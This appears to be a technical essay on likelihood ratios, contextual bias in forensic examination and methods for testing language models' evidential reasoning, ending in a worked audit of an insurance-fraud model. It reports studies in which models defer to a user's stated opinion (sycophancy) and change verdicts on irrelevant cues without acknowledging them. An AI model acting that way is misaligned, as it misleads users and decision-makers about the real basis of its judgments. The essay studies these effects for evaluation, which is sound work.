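*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* summarises this as examiners changing 17% of their judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi, but all four changes followed a story that pointed to innocence. The difference between 4 changes in 24 and 2 in 24 could also easily be due to chance.

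The direction of the effect can also vary. In another experiment, some fingerprint specialists learned a famous expert's conclusion before checking a comparison. They reached fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than a control group.

The case for contextual bias therefore rests on many studies rather than on these two. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such effects in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Context seems to affect judgments of ambiguous evidence the most. Dror's group had earlier asked 27 students to judge whether pairs of fingerprints matched. The students declared a match for 47% of the unclear pairs without a story, and for 58% after seeing stories and photographs of violent crimes. The stories made no difference to clear pairs. However, the conditions always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue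 might explain part of the rise.

### What a confession should change

An examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed has good reason to think the suspect left the print. But the confession doesn't change how similar the prints are or how rare their features are, so it should change the prior odds but not the print's LR.

Bill Thompson's *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives this distinction a formal definition, based on the work of the US National Commission on Forensic Science. With E for the evidence and C for the contextual information, C is irrelevant to the examiner's task if both of these hold:

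P(E | H₁, C) = P(E | H₁)

P(E | H₂, C) = P(E | H₂)

If either fails, C is relevant. For example, an examiner should know that a print came from a curved surface, which can distort it, or that police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, because the sole will have worn down.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the print has an LR of 100, and the confession, which is independent of the print, has an LR of 20. The posterior odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If the examiner lets the confession raise the print's LR to 2,000, a court that also hears the confession will count it twice and arrive at 40 to 1, or 98%.

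Context may make examiners' conclusions more accurate, as some of them argue, in the sense that they name the right person more often. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports an analysis by Thompson in which irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches.

The bullet study, where an identification had an LR of 109, shows how this could happen. Suppose details of a brutal murder made the examiners less strict, so that they identified 85% of matching pairs instead of 75%, and 3% of non-matching pairs instead of 0.7%. They would correctly identify more matching pairs, but the LR would fall to 28 without the court knowing.

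### Blind examination and sequential unmasking

The simplest safeguard is to keep irrelevant information from the examiner. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* lists what a fingerprint examiner needs, including the type of surface, the mark's position on the object, and the method that made it visible. A suspect's alibi and criminal record are not on the list. Someone else in the laboratory has to read the file and remove them.

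Some information is both necessary and biasing. An examiner can't compare two samples without seeing the suspect's, but seeing it first may affect which features the examiner notices in the sample from the scene. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA, proposed that the analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Dror, Thompson and others later extended this to other comparisons as linear sequential unmasking, which also limits changes to the recorded result after the examiner sees the suspect's sample and requires the examiner to document them.

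Both safeguards are easy to apply to a language model. A new chat that contains only the hypotheses and the clue is a blind examination, as long as the software doesn't add anything from the user's profile or earlier chats. For sequential unmasking, the evaluator asks for the LR before showing the model the rest of the file, and keeps both the first answer and any revision.

### The same test for a model

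To find out whether a model needs these safeguards, an evaluator can hold the clue fixed, vary one irrelevant item and measure the change in the log LR. In the invoice example, the clue was a recent change of bank details:

| Item | Two versions to compare | Should the prior change? | Should the clue's LR change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | The supplier's owner has admitted or denied fraud | Yes | No |
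| User's belief | The user thinks the invoice is fraudulent or genuine | Only if the user may know something more | No |
| Party asking | The question comes from the customer's or the supplier's lawyer | No | No |
| Wording | The bank details are "new" or "different" | No | No |

The confession must not describe how the fraud worked. Such a description could change the probability that a fraudulent invoice would contain new bank details, which would make the confession relevant to the likelihood ratio.

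An evaluator who uses implied LRs needs to include the item in the question about the prior as well as the one about the posterior. In the invoice example, prior odds of 1 to 4 and an LR of 10 implied a posterior of 71%. Adding a confession with an LR of 20 raises the prior odds to 5 to 1 and the posterior to 98%, but the clue's LR is still 10 and the model has made no mistake.

The evaluator should also run each prompt many times. Suppose that 20 runs without the user's belief give an average log₁₀ LR of 1.0, 20 runs with it give 1.3, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.2. The shift is 0.3, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, so the user's belief multiplied the LR by 1.5 to 2.6. With only one run of each prompt, a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. All 40 runs use the same invoice and count as one case, so the test needs many invoices.

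Adding a sentence might change the model's answer regardless of the sentence's content. A third version with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one giving the day the invoice arrived, would show whether this happens. The evaluator should report the mean absolute shift as well as the mean shift, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did with the order of clues.

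Researchers have run similar tests on scores and verdicts. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) keeps a financial document fixed and varies the information the model gets about the user. The model's supposedly neutral score for the document can change with the user, an effect the paper calls "user-context spillover". The paper also separates two possible causes. A model might retrieve different passages for different users, or it might interpret the same passages differently. An evaluator can rule out the first by putting the evidence directly in the prompt.

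*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added cues about a text's source or date to prompts that asked models to choose between two answers. The models, which included GPT-4o and other older ones, often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue, so testing for this influence requires varying the prompt, not just reading the model's explanation. The shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual answers, which fits the finding that fingerprint examiners are more open to bias when the prints are ambiguous.

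In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), by contrast, irrelevant text barely changed the accuracy of most models that judged whether requests were safe. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because accuracy stays the same when as many verdicts become right as become wrong.

If a given context always shifted the likelihood ratio by the same amount, recalibration could remove the shift. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the shift is constant. In its tests, the effect of logically irrelevant context differed between models and depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible answers.

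### The user's opinion as false evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In terms of likelihood ratios, a sycophantic model treats the user's opinion as stronger evidence than it is. *BASIL* tries to separate this from a reasonable response to someone's opinion by comparing three prompts. The first gives some evidence and asks for the probability of an outcome. The second adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces that person's name with "I".

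The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular country. The researchers measured the change in log odds, which the table converts into the number by which each change multiplied the odds:

| Model | Adding a named person's belief | Changing the named person to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.9 |
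| Mistral 7B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(The conversion assumes that the paper uses natural logarithms.)

All the shifts in the last column were statistically significant, but their sizes varied greatly. For the smallest Llama model, "I believe" had as much effect as a clue with an LR of about 3, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 it added almost nothing to a stranger's opinion. The size also depended on how the researchers asked, since the smallest model's figure fell from 3.2 to 1.4 when they sampled five answers to each question. None of these models is close to the strongest ones now available.

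The comparison assumes that the user is no better informed than the named person. That is reasonable for a moral question, but a user who asks about their own negotiation may know things that the prompt leaves out. The researchers also didn't ask the model for a prior that included the user's belief, so their results show that the posterior moved, but not whether the model gave the evidence a different likelihood ratio.

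Adding the user's belief had little overall effect on coherence. The typical gap between a model's posterior and the one its own probabilities imply changed by −0.03 to +0.06. The paper reports that the gap grew when a model had already updated too much and then moved further towards the user's belief, which is true by definition, because the model was already past the implied posterior.

The researchers then trained the smallest Llama model on its own most coherent answers, using the same answers for all three prompts. The effect of attributing the belief to the user instead of a named person fell from 3.2 to 1.1, but the effect of adding a named person's belief rose from about 1 to 1.9. The training therefore partly replaced deference to the user with deference to anyone whose belief was in the prompt.

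### How far advocates move AI judges

A judge should respond to arguments without letting the lawyers' skill decide the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the advocate affects the decision when language models fill both roles. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 set-ups, using either the same models or different ones, decided the cases.

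The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if the advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time against any other. The more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won between 63% and 91%.

The averages slightly overstate the effect. Each pair of advocates had only about 100 trials, and the measure counts every departure from 50%, in either direction, so a judge that tossed a coin would seem to favour the "better" advocate about 54% of the time. This bias is far too small to explain the largest values.

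Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides, and ran one-sided trials in which the judge first decided without arguments and then read one for the opposite conclusion:

| Judge | Highest win rate for one advocate over another | Verdict changed when order reversed | Changed after opposing argument | Same, with its first answer in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
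| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The first figure for Gemini is for version 3 and the others are for 3.1. Except for GPT-5 nano, the figures are for the higher of two reasoning settings or for a reasoning model.)

GPT-5 nano probably couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one, although it looks like the most independent judge on the first measure alone. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 58% of trials, and a single opposing argument usually changed it too. It chose the side that came first 51% of the time, so a test for an average preference for either position would have found nothing wrong.

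The same kind of argument was five times as likely to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict when it came as a user's reply to the model's answer. The law and the facts were the same, so this looks like sycophancy. GPT-5.1 showed no such increase.

Some of the order effects may be random variation. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Its verdicts differed in 11% of cases when the order of the arguments was reversed, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time without arguments, so the 18% of its verdicts that differed with the order reversed is well above what chance would produce. Repeating the prompts with the arguments in their original order would have been a better control.

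The persuasion came at least partly from legal content. Advocates that had read a summary of the real arguments beat otherwise identical advocates that hadn't in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

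Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports the researchers' concern that AI judges could favour whoever has the better lawyer or the better AI tools.

### When an argument is evidence

An advocate may change a judge's mind by teaching the judge something, either a new fact or a consequence of known facts that the judge had missed.

Even the quality of an argument can be evidence, because it is usually easier to argue well for the right side. Suppose a mediocre advocate writes a convincing argument in 40% of cases when their side is right and 10% when it is wrong. A convincing argument from this advocate has an LR of 4. A brilliant advocate might do so in 90% and 75% of cases, which gives an LR of only 1.2. A judge who knows how skilled the advocates are should therefore give less weight to a convincing argument from the better one.

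The same reasoning applies to a user's belief. If users are right about such questions 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and have information that isn't in the prompt, their belief has an LR of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If they formed the belief from the clue the model is already weighing, the belief adds no evidence, like a repeated report from one source.

Neither *BASIL* nor the study of AI judges can fully separate learning from persuasion. Suttle and Lillis chose cases on which experts disagree, so no verdict is clearly right. A design that could separate the two needs the following:

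- Cases with known answers, so that the evaluator can see whether an argument moves the model towards the truth.
- Arguments for the true side and the false side by the same advocate, with the same length and effort.
- A version of each argument that adds a fact and another that only restates the file more forcefully. In the invoice case, the new fact might be that the supplier confirmed the new account by telephone. The forceful version might say that any experienced auditor would approve the payment.
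- Speakers whose accuracy the prompt states and varies. The shift should grow with their accuracy and disappear when they are right only half the time.
- Repeats of the unchanged prompt, and both orders if two sides argue.

The evaluator can then compare Cllr before and after the model reads the arguments. Suppose the model starts with an LR of 4 in favour of the truth in every case, which gives a Cllr of 0.32. It then reads an argument for the true side in half the cases and for the false side in the rest. If arguments for the true side raise the LR to 16 and arguments for the false side lower it to 1, both shift the LR by the same factor and the average log LR doesn't change. But Cllr rises to 0.54, which means the model now weighs the cases worse overall. If arguments for the false side lower the LR only to 3, Cllr falls to 0.25, because the improvement from arguments for the true side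 outweighs the harm from the others.

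## Putting the strength of evidence into words

Forensic scientists who use LRs often give the court a phrase such as "strong support" instead of a number. *Only a Sith Deals in Absolutes* (Arès and Ostrum, 2026) says that this is still usual in handwriting examination. A language model that reads case files has to interpret these phrases, and one that drafts reports has to choose them. The two tasks need separate tests because a model may do well at only one of them.

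### The ENFSI scale

A verbal scale is a fixed table that matches ranges of LRs with phrases. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) included one in its 2015 guideline. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, adapt it in two forms:

| LR | The findings provide … for H₁ relative to H₂ | If H₁ is true rather than H₂, the findings are … |
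|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | no support either way | about equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | weak support | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | far more probable |
| 1 million or more | extremely strong support | exceedingly more probable |

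For an LR below 1, the expert swaps the hypotheses and inverts the ratio, so an LR of 1/50 is moderate support for H₂.

The phrases in the last column compare the probability of the findings under two hypotheses, as an LR does. Morrison and colleagues argue that "support" phrases don't really express LRs, because they leave this comparison out. Yet the 17 papers they reviewed tested only "support" phrases.

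ENFSI wants experts to decide on a number first and then look up the matching phrase. The range of numbers assigned to each phrase is a convention, and other scales use different ranges. According to *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (2016), using a scale is optional under the guideline, but each institution should keep to a single one.

Any scale loses information, because it gives LRs of 1,000 and 9,999 the same phrase but 999 and 1,001 different ones. Phrases are also hard to combine. If two independent clues each provide moderate support, their combined LR could be anything from 100 to 10,000, so a reader who has only the phrases can't tell whether the total is moderately strong or strong.

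### Strong support for an improbable hypothesis

Suppose a shoe mark has an LR of 5,000, and 100,000 other shoes could have made it. The prior odds are 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. The expert is right to report strong support for the hypothesis that the suspect's shoe made the mark, but the hypothesis is still probably false. A hypothesis can also be nearly certain when the evidence supports it only weakly, if it was already likely. With prior odds of 20 to 1, an LR of 4 gives a probability of about 99%.

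"Strong support" therefore describes how much the evidence should change the odds, not what the odds should be afterwards. *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a primer for lawyers, gives an example of a report that names both hypotheses. In it, the findings strongly support the view that Mr S's right shoe, rather than an unknown shoe, left the mark. Champod and colleagues warn that ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

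### How people misread the phrases

The lowest verbal grade of support can have the opposite of its intended effect, a result Martire calls the weak evidence effect. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave students and online participants expert evidence in numbers or words. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an LR of 4.5 made mock jurors think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, but the matching phrase, "weak or limited" support, made them think guilt less likely than before they heard the evidence.

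The effect did not appear when the weak support favoured the defence. Perhaps people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, so they take "weak" as a sign that the case has failed.

A 2014 follow-up study, included in Morrison and colleagues' review, measured how many participants moved in the wrong direction. The share was 64% when participants saw only the phrase, 32% when they could also see the whole scale, and 13% when they were given a number.

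People also update in the right direction but by too little. In the studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed, an LR of 1 million often produced a median implied LR below 10, whether the expert used words or numbers. Differences in strength sometimes had no effect. In one experiment, people gave about the same probability for LRs of 5 and 55, and a higher probability that barely changed across LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

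Some of this caution may be reasonable. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested 541 people and found that they gave the same LR more weight when it came from DNA than when it came from a shoeprint. They may have doubted that a shoeprint could be so informative. Several studies also measured beliefs about guilt, although the expert's LR concerned only the source of a trace.

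Thompson and Newman also asked people whether certain interpretations of the evidence were correct. Two of these interpretations were examples of the prosecutor's fallacy, such as treating a 1 in 100 chance of a coincidental match as a 1 in 100 chance that the DNA came from someone else. The share of people who accepted at least one of the two was 86% when the strength of the evidence was given as a likelihood ratio, 78% when it was given as a random match probability (the chance that a random person would match), and 26% when it was given in words.

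The fallacious sentences contained numbers, so people may have agreed with whatever resembled the testimony, which weakens this result as an argument for words. In a later study, 84% of people who had seen phrases failed to reject a fallacious statement, compared with 93% for LRs and 74% for random match probabilities. The fallacy is much rarer when researchers ask for probabilities before and after the evidence and look for answers that match the fallacy. Two studies that did this found rates of 2% to 17%.

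Explaining LRs to people has not helped much so far. In a 2025 experiment with videotaped testimony, 7 of the 232 people who heard an explanation updated their odds by the stated LR, compared with 2 of the 272 who heard none. These counts exclude people who started from even odds, because for them the correct answer and the fallacious one are the same.

### Words or numbers

The main argument for reporting numbers is that "strong support" has no exact meaning until someone looks it up in a table. A court can multiply a number by its prior odds, and a researcher can check it against cases with known answers. Numbers also cause the weak evidence effect less often. SWGDAM (2025), a working group on DNA analysis in the United States, tells laboratories to report the numerical LR whichever side it favours, except when the result is an exclusion, and lets them add a verbal description.

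Supporters of phrases reply that LRs are hard for lay people to grasp, which is why the forensic scientist Ian Evett suggested a scale in 1987. A number can also look more exact than it is, since an examiner with no data on how common a feature is may have little basis for choosing 400 over 4,000. But an expert who follows ENFSI's procedure has to choose a number anyway, and reporting only the phrase hides that guess and doesn't make it more accurate.

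The experiments don't settle the question. Morrison and colleagues conclude that no format has made people update correctly, and they recommend that future research concentrate on numbers, possibly with phrases added. The case for numbers is stronger for a language model, because software can turn an LR of 400 into "moderately strong support" but nobody can recover the 400 from the phrase. A model's report could therefore give the number, the phrase and the whole scale.

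### Testing how a model reads an expert's phrase

The reading test measures how much an expert's phrase moves a model's odds. The evaluator asks the model for the odds that the suspect's shoe made the mark, with and without the phrase in the prompt, and checks whether the implied LR falls within the range for that phrase.

The evaluator then repeats the test in two versions, one with the number in place of the phrase and one with the phrase and the whole scale together. Comparing the results shows whether an error comes from the wording or from a general failure to update.

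The prior odds should be far from even, so that the prosecutor's fallacy leads to a wrong answer. If they are 1 to 1,000, "strong support" should give a posterior between 50% and 91%, but a model that commits the fallacy would treat an LR of 1,000 as posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 and answer 99.9%.

An evaluator can test for the weak evidence effect with a case that has a prior of 20%. "Weak support" should raise this to between 33% and 71%, and any answer below 20% shows the effect. The test should include weak support for each side, because people showed the effect only when the evidence favoured the prosecution.

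Morrison and colleagues' advice for experiments on people also applies to tests of models. They recommend asking about the source of the mark rather than guilt, and asking for the answer in odds. If a model can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99, its implied LR can't exceed 99 × 99 = 9,801, which is too low for "very strong support". They also suggest asking what the odds would be if the stated LR were right. A model that answers this correctly but moves its own odds less may understand the phrase but distrust the expert.

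No published study appears to have given language models the ENFSI phrases in this way. Researchers have studied a related skill, interpreting words such as "likely".

### How models interpret probability words

"Likely" describes a probability, which depends on the prior odds as well as the evidence. If a model's probability rises from 20% to 70%, the implied LR is about 9, but a model could arrive at "likely" after evidence of any strength. Studies of such words can therefore show whether a model attaches stable numbers to vague language, but not whether it understands "moderate support".

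By 2024, language models could already interpret words like "likely" fairly well. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) gave models and people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Seven of the ten models agreed with the typical human answers better than individual people did.

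But the models' own beliefs influenced their estimates of what the speaker believed. When the statements were general knowledge, six of the better models answered 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker had used the same words. The gap for people was much smaller. If a model treats forensic phrases similarly, it may interpret "moderate support" as stronger evidence when it already assigns a high probability to guilt, which would count its prior twice. An evaluator can check for this by using the same phrase with several priors.

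Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 verbal expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

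They also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. A model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and GPT-5.4 nano by 26.8. A model that always answered 50 would miss by about 25 points on average.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it did not remove the upward shift. It also introduced new mistakes. In some runs, gpt-oss-20b estimated how probable the text of the prompt was instead of what "almost certain" means. GPT-5.4 nano once gave an explanation that concluded "impossible" means 90%.

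Petridis and colleagues leave comparative phrases, such as "more likely than", for future work. These are the closest to the wording of an LR.

### GPT-4o as a juror

*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how a model reads forensic testimony. It repeats, with GPT-4o, an experiment that Garrett, Scurich and Crozier ran on human mock jurors in 2020.

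In the case, a masked robber fires a shot into the floor of a shop. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a 9-mm handgun, and a firearm examiner compares it with the bullet. The examiner's conclusion came in seven versions:

- Inconclusive: the marks did not agree enough to show that the same tool made them.
- Cannot be excluded: the defendant's gun could not be ruled out.
- Identification: the defendant's gun fired the bullet.
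- Ballistic certainty: an identification "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty".
- More likely than not: an identification, which the examiner explained as meaning that the bullet more likely than not came from the gun.
- Complete agreement: the marks were consistent with the gun, and the class characteristics, such as calibre, agreed completely.
- Justice Department wording: an identification, with the statement that the examiner would not expect to find the same combination of features in another source.

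Half the prompts included a cross-examination, in which the examiner relied on personal judgement, claimed an error rate of zero and had not heard of the PCAST report. Material from that report was included in half of the prompts with a cross-examination and half of those without. With 200 runs of each combination, there were 7 × 2 × 2 × 200 = 5,600 responses. Each contained a verdict, a probability that the defendant had fired the shot, and ratings of the scientific evidence.

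| Conclusion | GPT-4o: guilty, all prompts | GPT-4o: guilty, unchallenged | People: guilty | GPT-4o: mean probability | People: mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 0% | 21% | 39.5% | 37.7% |
| Cannot be excluded | 0.3% | 0.5% | 39% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| Identification | 12% | 49% | 61% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Ballistic certainty | 19% | 73% | 55% | 61.5% | 67.9% |
| More likely than not | 10% | 38% | 60% | 61.4% | 69.5% |
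| Complete agreement | 6% | 24% | 55% | 58.7% | 65.5% |
| Justice Department | 19% | 76% | 62% | 62.5% | 69.3% |

("Unchallenged" means without the cross-examination or the PCAST material. The paper does not give these percentages, but they follow from its counts.)

Overall, GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of its responses and people in 50.4%, which Pompedda and colleagues see as a basic difference in how the two decide. But nearly all of GPT-4o's guilty verdicts came from the unchallenged prompts. With those prompts, it convicted in 52% of the trials with one of the last five conclusions, close to the human rates of 55% to 62%.

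The wording affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than people's. In unchallenged trials, its conviction rate ranged from 24% for "complete agreement" to 76% for the Justice Department wording. Pompedda and colleagues find the 24% surprising because they regard "complete agreement" as the most definite phrase. The phrase is arguably weaker than an identification, since many guns share a calibre and "consistent with" rules out very little. If so, GPT-4o's verdicts reflected a real difference in strength that people missed.

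Challenging the evidence with either a cross-examination or the PCAST material almost eliminated convictions. There were 4 guilty verdicts in the 2,800 responses with a cross-examination, compared with 521 in the 2,800 without one. There was 1 guilty verdict with the PCAST material, compared with 524 without it. People in the original experiment hardly responded to the cross-examination.

Cross-examination of the examiner lowered GPT-4o's probability that the defendant had fired the shot, unless the examiner's conclusion was "inconclusive", in which case it raised the probability. This makes sense if an inconclusive result is mild evidence for the defence, because discrediting the examiner then weakens that evidence.

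The effect of the PCAST material is harder to interpret. Those prompts also called the model an "expert juror" instead of a "juror", which may have made it more cautious. The material mentioned a false-positive rate that could be as high as 1 in 46. Even at that rate, an identification would have an LR of about 35 if examiners identified three-quarters of matching bullets. That LR may not be enough for a conviction, but it should raise the odds considerably.

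Pompedda and colleagues suggest that models with such material could support legal decisions. Their results can't show that the model judged the evidence better, because the case has no known answer. A juror who ignored all firearm evidence would also convict less often. All 5,600 responses came from one model, which is now old, and concern one invented case.

### How far an identification moved the odds

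Pompedda and colleagues do not calculate LRs, but their means allow a rough estimate, which is not part of their study. It compares the odds after an identification with the odds after "inconclusive":

GPT-4o: (0.622 / 0.378) / (0.395 / 0.605) ≈ 2.5

People: (0.691 / 0.309) / (0.377 / 0.623) ≈ 3.7

In the black-box study of bullets, an identification had an LR of about 109, which would raise a probability from 39.5% to 98.6%, not 62.2%. GPT-4o and the human jurors both seem to have greatly undervalued the identification.

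The comparison is rough, partly because the LR of 109 is about whether the gun fired the bullet, while the jurors had to say whether the defendant fired the shot. If a juror is sure about the gun but thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else had it during the robbery, the juror's probability that the defendant fired the shot can't go above 70%, however strong the match is. From a starting probability of 39.5%, the odds can therefore rise at most 3.6-fold.

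The means for GPT-4o also combine all four sets of prompts, including those that attacked the examiner's methods, so the change in odds was probably larger in the trials where those methods went unchallenged.

A third problem works in the other direction, because the calculation treats "inconclusive" as no evidence. The three grades of inconclusive answer in the bullet study had LRs of about 1, 1/3 and 1/10, so the odds after an identification should be between 109 and about 1,090 times the odds after an inconclusive result. The observed changes look even smaller against that range.

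A better experiment would ask models whether the gun fired the bullet, include a version with no expert testimony, and report the results for each set of prompts separately.

### Testing what a model writes

For the writing test, the evaluator gives a model evidence of known strength and asks for a paragraph that a court could use. Suppose the evidence is the shoe mark from the burglary, with an LR of 100. The paragraph might contain any of these sentences:

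| Sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A match is 100 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did. | Correct |
| About 1 in 100 other shoes would also match. | Correct |
| The suspect's shoe is 100 times more likely than another shoe to have made the mark. | Prosecutor's fallacy |
| There is a 1% chance that another shoe made the mark. | Prosecutor's fallacy |
| The match strongly supports the view that the suspect's shoe made the mark. | Wrong phrase for this LR, and no second hypothesis |
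| The suspect's shoe probably made the mark. | Unfounded without prior odds |

One group of researchers counted people as committing the fallacy if they agreed that there was "more than a 50% chance" that a fingermark came from the suspect. Morrison and colleagues point out that people could have validly reached that conclusion by combining the evidence with their own prior odds. If the prompt includes prior odds, the evaluator should calculate the posterior and compare it with what the model wrote.

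People who check the text may miss the fallacy themselves. In a 1998 study, 15% of criminal-justice professionals, 32% of forensic-science students and 69% of forensic-medicine students accepted statements from real cases that contained the fallacy. A language model may make the same mistake, so the evaluator should first test any checker on a mixture of correct and fallacious sentences.

The test should have the model write summaries, headlines and full paragraphs as well as judge whether given sentences are fallacious, because a model that can spot the fallacy may still commit it when it shortens a report. People's error rates also differed greatly between judging sentences and giving their own probabilities. In an example from Belem and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" for a claim about climate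 change that it agreed with, but used "possible link" for a claim about vaccines and autism that it rejected.

A model may also use a phrase consistently but with an unusual meaning. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a probability to each of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence, based on whether its answers to science questions were correct. "Almost certain" got 0.68, compared with 0.92 in studies of people, and "very likely" got 0.36, compared with 0.85. "Likely" got 0, which can't be taken literally, since it would mean that such answers were always wrong. These numbers describe how GPT-4o uses the words in its own answers. It might still interpret the words normally when someone else writes them, as it mostly did in Belem and colleagues' test.

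An evaluator can measure how strong the evidence is when a model writes "strong support" by counting how often it uses the phrase, as with a firearm examiner's "identification". Suppose the model reports "strong support" for fraud on 300 of 1,000 fraudulent invoices and 6 of 1,000 genuine ones. The phrase then has an LR of 0.3/0.006 = 50, which is only moderate support on the ENFSI scale.

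## Auditing a model's evidential reasoning in high-stakes decisions

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to flag claims that may be fraudulent. A flag can delay an honest person's claim or lead to its rejection, so the insurer needs to know how much weight to give the flag. A seven-step audit can determine this. The example here is an invented claim for a watch stolen in a burglary, which the model assesses from five clues.

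### Fixing the hypotheses

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the claimant staged the burglary, and H₂ the hypothesis that the burglary happened and the claim is honest. The insurer writes both down before the model or anyone else reads the file, because changing them later can change the likelihood ratios.

The LR can depend on whether H₂ includes exaggerated claims, in which a burglar really took the watch but the claimant added a few things to the list. Suppose a photo of the watch dated after the burglary turns up in 20% of staged claims and, because of wrong camera clocks, in 2% of honest ones. If H₂ covers only honest claims, the LR is 10. If exaggerated claims make up a tenth of H₂ and have such photos as often as staged claims do, the probability under H₂ rises to 3.8% and the LR falls to 5.3. An investigator who picked the definition after seeing the photo could therefore almost double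 the LR.

Lund and Iyer add that the hypotheses must cover everything the decision-maker thinks could be true. This example leaves out exaggerated claims, so its probabilities apply only to claims that are either staged or honest.

### Recording each clue

For each clue, the model records the probability under both hypotheses, the LR, and any other clue it depends on:

| Clue | If staged | If honest | LR | Depends on |
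|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy was less than two months old | 20% | 4% | 5 | – |
| The claimant had recently raised the cover | 30% | 15% | 2 | New policy |
| The photo of the watch is dated after the burglary | 20% | 2% | 10 | – |
| There was no sign of forced entry | 60% | 30% | 2 | – |
| A neighbour reported a stranger near the house | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | – |

(The percentages for raised cover are for claims on new policies.)

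The record should also give the source of each probability. The 4% in the first row deserves more trust if it comes from a count of the insurer's settled claims than if the model estimated it. The model fills in the record before it sees the investigator's opinion, and the auditor keeps the prompt and model version with the record so that someone else can repeat the assessment.

### Recalculating the total

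The auditor then multiplies the LRs outside the model:

5 × 2 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 100

Suppose the model's own summary gives 300. The difference comes from the raised cover, for which the model recorded the correct LR of 2 but used 6 in its total. Among all claims, 30% of staged ones and 5% of honest ones follow a recent increase in cover, which gives an LR of 6. But people who have just bought a policy are often still adjusting it, so 15% of honest claims on new policies follow an increase, and the LR is only 2.

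If 1 claim in 100 is staged, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A total likelihood ratio of 300 would then give a 75% probability that this burglary was staged, and a ratio of 100 would give 50%.

### Removing one clue at a time

The record may still be a poor account of what moved the model. To check, the auditor gives the model the full file in a new chat, without the record, and asks for a total LR. The auditor then repeats this with copies of the file that each lack one item. Suppose the model, now warned about the new policy, gives an average total of 100 for the full file over 20 runs, and these averages for the shortened ones:

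| Item removed | Total implied by the record | Model's average total |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 60 | 55 |
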